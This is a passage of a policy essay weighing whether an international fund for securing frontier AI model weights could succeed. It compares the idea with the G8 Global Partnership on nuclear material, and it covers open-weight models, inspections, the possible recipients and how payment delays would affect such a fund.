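*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on the largest training runs. An international technical body would examine the code and data for smaller runs and could ask for copies of the models. The draft requires that body to "maintain robust security practices" and forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away.

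It also has a clear funding rule. Members of an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would pay assessed contributions to the coalition's regular budget, on a scale they would set themselves. Each member would owe a share of whatever the budget came to, which is much closer to sharing a bill than anything the leaders agreed at Kananaskis. But the rule covers only the coalition's own costs and does not assign anyone the cost of securing a developer's data centre.

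*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes confining a model's weights to a few buildings as a promising way for governments to monitor how others use the model under an agreement. This works only if the security is extremely strong and another party can verify it, which could take many years.

Two other proposals would not settle who pays to secure model weights. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power used in training, signed by China and the NATO members, who would comply mainly to protect their reputations. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. *International Agreements on AI Safety*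 (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a pooled research laboratory as a way to attract signatories, though this would share the cost of research rather than security.

A comparison with the Partnership has to start with a hypothetical fund for protecting other people's weights, because none of these proposals would create one.

### The argument from the Partnership

A supporter of such a fund could argue as follows:

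1. The theft of weights anywhere endangers everyone.
2. Some of those who hold weights cannot or will not pay to protect them.
3. Outsiders can pay for protection without learning the holder's secrets.
4. The holder will let them check the work.
5. Governments that pledge money will pay it.

It would follow that governments can make everyone safer by pledging money to protect the worst-guarded weights.

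Russian nuclear material fitted the first two premises very well in 2002. Model weights fit them less well.

### When theft adds little danger

Thieves gain less from stealing model weights if they can download a comparable model for free, whereas a kilogram of highly enriched uranium is just as dangerous whether it comes from a poor laboratory or a rich one.

Some developers publish their models' weights and then lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards easily. Hedlin also reports a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in their ability to carry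 out cyberattacks.

A hacker would therefore gain very little by stealing a model that open models have already overtaken, however poorly it is secured. The theft of a frontier model endangers everyone, but where cyberattacks are concerned, that danger may last less than a year for any one model. Open models could take longer to catch up in other dangerous abilities, which the estimate does not cover.

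This weakens the case for helping whoever has the worst security. But a developer may run copies of the same frontier model in twenty data centres, and then a thief needs to break into only the worst-guarded one, as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* predicts that companies will build many AI data centres outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. A fund should therefore look for poorly secured sites that hold frontier models.

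Rivals can also acquire much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count outputs among the assets that need protection, but a company that sells its model's answers cannot keep them secret. The techniques behind AI progress leak too. RAND, in a later extension of its work on weights, describes them as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than a file.

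Weight security still serves a purpose despite distillation. A distilled model costs money to train and usually imitates the original imperfectly, so the original is still worth stealing. But even if governments paid for perfect weight security, they would block only one of several ways to obtain a model's capabilities.

### Rich owners

The companies that hold most frontier weights are among the richest in the world. IAPS reports that American operators of AI data centres plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A $1 billion fund would equal at most 0.5 per cent of one year's planned investment.

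It is more plausible that the companies won't pay. IFP argues that a company that spends heavily on security by itself falls behind competitors that don't. But one leading company has accepted a delay without being forced to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Six weeks is still a small part of the years that SL5 would take.

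If a company can afford to secure its weights but won't, its government can order it to. Illinois has passed a law that will require large frontier developers to protect their weights from January 2027 (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches for the United States in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* and judged that government-enforced standards would achieve the most security. Such standards would probably also cost the industry the most and could shut out small firms. This is a reason to give small firms modest public help, but a weak reason to help large ones.

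Public money for a large AI developer would revive the complaint that aid is fungible, because the company could use the money it saved on guards to buy more chips. Donor governments struggled to defend aid to an oil-rich Russia, and they would find it harder to defend aid to a company that competes with companies in their own countries.

Companies cannot buy some kinds of protection. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and IFP wants American intelligence agencies to test important AI systems with realistic attacks. These services could be worth more to a developer than a grant, but each government can provide them to its own companies without an international fund.

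### Secrets and inspections

A donor could pay for a fence around a Russian nuclear storage site without learning how to design a warhead. Helping to secure a data centre reveals much more, because an engineer who installs security equipment there learns how the network works and where it is weak, and may also pick up research methods.

The recipient also has to trust the donated equipment. Unlike a crane donated for work on submarines, a donated encryption device might leak whatever passes through it. Thiergart and colleagues list compromised components among the main threats, and their draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. A recipient could accept one from the donor and supply the other. However, the draft does not settle whether even several devices in a row would be enough against a determined state.

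Better chips might reduce the need for inspectors. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme by the company OPAQUE, but the company's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that keeps custody of weights could one day let several countries verify each other's commitments. Governments could not yet base an agreement on this technology.

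Even willing recipients would have trouble proving that they had kept to the agreement. Inspectors at the Mayak store could in principle count the containers, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inspection of a data centre cannot show that no other copy exists. Donors could check that the security they paid for was good, but not whether the weights had been copied before it was installed.

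### Three possible recipients

How much these problems matter depends on who receives the money.

| | Poorer state with its own model | Allied state with a strong developer | Rival power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to others from theft | Small, unless the model is ahead of open ones | Large | Large, unless the developer publishes the weights |
| Need for outside money | Real | Slight | Slight |
| Likely view of foreign inspectors | Acceptable | Unwelcome | Unacceptable unless inspections are mutual |
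| Obstacles most likely to recur | Legal terms, upkeep | Access, liability, support at home | Access, transparency, mistrust of equipment |

A poorer state has good reason to want its own model. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that states keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, in case they lose access to foreign services.

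A state that needed money to secure model weights would be in a similar position to Russia in 2002. Donors would have to agree with it on tax and liability, though small donors could instead pay through a larger donor's programme. Upkeep would remain a problem after the donors left, because security staff would still have to update software and watch for intruders. GAO had the same concern about upkeep at Russian nuclear sites.

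But the weights that a poorer state can lawfully obtain will often be open ones, which anyone can download, so guarding them against theft would be a waste. Protecting them from tampering would be useful, but mainly to the state itself, so paying for it looks more like ordinary development aid than threat reduction. Other countries would benefit more from the spending if the state also hosted a copy of a foreign frontier model.

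An allied state would face a real danger but would not need the money. Access would probably cause the worst disputes. An American order that shuts out all foreign nationals makes no exception for allies, and a government that will not let a British engineer use a model is unlikely to let one examine the model's security. Liability would also be a problem again, in a new form. If donated equipment stopped a training run, the developer could lose weeks of expensive computing, and the donors would want a promise that it would not sue them. Allies would probably do better to agree on a common security standard, which each government would enforce at home and make its own companies pay for.

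For Western donors, the obvious rival power is China. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the best Chinese models are close enough to the frontier to be worth guarding. But Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and donors would gain nothing from guarding weights that the developer then publishes. They could ask the developer to stop publishing, but that would take a separate negotiation, and the aim is disputed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

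A rival would probably be at least as protective of its leading AI laboratories as Russia was of its military biological institutes. The donor's own intelligence services would also be an obstacle. The United States had no use for stolen Russian plutonium, but governments have strong reasons to steal each other's best models, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, and security that kept out criminals would also keep out the donor's spies. A government might accept losing that access if it was more afraid of criminals or terrorists, but its agencies would find it hard to agree.

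Rival governments could exchange inspections instead of money. Scher and colleagues point out that the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow left each party responsible for implementing and verifying them. In 2026 IFP recommended that the United States use its official dialogue with China on AI to prepare verification measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the two governments to go further and negotiate a slowdown in AI development. Each side would then have its own reason to guard its weights, because a theft could wreck the deal.

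### An illustration: ten donors and $1 billion

If ten governments pledged $100 million each over five years, the total would be $1 billion. At an even pace, they would pay $500 million in the first 30 months. Halfway through the Partnership's ten years, the seven large donors other than the United States and Russia had paid 26% of their pledges. If the ten governments had paid the same share by their own midpoint, they would have paid $260 million. To keep their promise, they would have to pay the other $740 million in the second half, nearly three times as fast.

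Even $260 million may be too optimistic. The Partnership's midpoint came after five years, and negotiations would not go twice as fast in a programme half as long. Germany, one of the better payers, had paid only about 11% of its pledge by 2005, roughly three years after the summit. If donors to the fund had paid the same share, it would have received about $110 million. But donors could pay faster if they chose work that needed no treaty, such as research at home.

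Even the full $1 billion would be at most a twentieth of the "tens of billions" that IFP expects full-scale facilities to need, so it would suit pilot sites, testing and research better than large data centres.

Late payment would matter more for model weights than it did for submarines. Most of the submarines were still at their moorings when the money came, and they could be scrapped just as well then as earlier. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading models in cyberattacks, then within seven months of the pledge anyone could download a model as capable of them as the one that led the field on the day of the pledge. By the 30th month, that open-weight model would have been available for about two years, and $740 million of the money to protect the original would still not have arrived.

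Late payments could still help protect that model's successors, since a shielded building or a vetted workforce remains useful for years. But they might arrive after developers had made the important choices. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve. In a delay as long as Italy's 32 months, a developer could finish a data centre, fill it with chips that lack the right security features and replace its best model several times. IAPS warns that including security from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way, so donors who paid late would have to pay more for it, if it could still be added at all.

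### Designing a fund

The easiest way to improve on the Kananaskis pledge would be for each donor to promise a minimum amount in one stated currency, without the words "up to". Governments could set the amounts by any rule they considered fair, and everyone would know what each of them owed. However, a parliament that budgets in yen or euros would have to find more money if its currency fell, so a cautious finance ministry might pledge less. Even so, a smaller firm promise seems better than a larger vague one. Donors could also agree on a fixed exchange rate at the start, which would move the exchange-rate risk to the fund.

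A baseline year would show how much of the money was new. If the donors chose 2026, only spending above that year's level would count. This would be unfair to governments that had started early, as Germany had with Russian chemical weapons, but donors could address that by publishing two totals, one for all spending and one for the increase. There is no good solution to the secrecy of some security spending, which would prevent outsiders from checking the baselines and tempt governments to set them too low.

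Every donor should report once a year, using the same closing date and the same definitions of commitment and expenditure. The Partnership's donors did not do this. The fund could publish amounts by donor and type of work but keep the sites confidential, because a detailed public list of upgrades would tell attackers which sites had not yet received any. These financial reports would provide little evidence of security. Simulated attacks would test it much better, but the public could not see the results because they would also have to stay secret.

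The legal terms should come before the pledges. A standard agreement could settle tax, liability, access, the ownership of research and the treatment of confidential information, and recipients could sign it before asking for money. Negotiating it could be slow. The MNEPR treaty on nuclear clean-up took four years, long enough for many generations of AI models. Applying the agreement provisionally from signature, as MNEPR's parties did, would save some time, but the hardest arguments about access would still have to be settled site by site.

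Finally, donors could pay into a pooled fund early, so that a recipient would deal with one manager instead of ten governments. Pooling does not guarantee speed, as Canada found with the nuclear clean-up fund. Giving ten governments a share in decisions about a site's weaknesses would also be risky, because a leak from any of them could help a thief.

That risk is smallest if the fund pays for things that everyone can use and that don't require access to anyone's site, such as chip security features, better verification methods and tested designs for small data centres. Chip security features are particularly suitable because, as Thiergart and colleagues warn, they take years to develop and buyers must influence the makers early. Rival powers could also use the results. Donors who worry about criminals stealing a rival's weights should welcome that, but their intelligence services may not.
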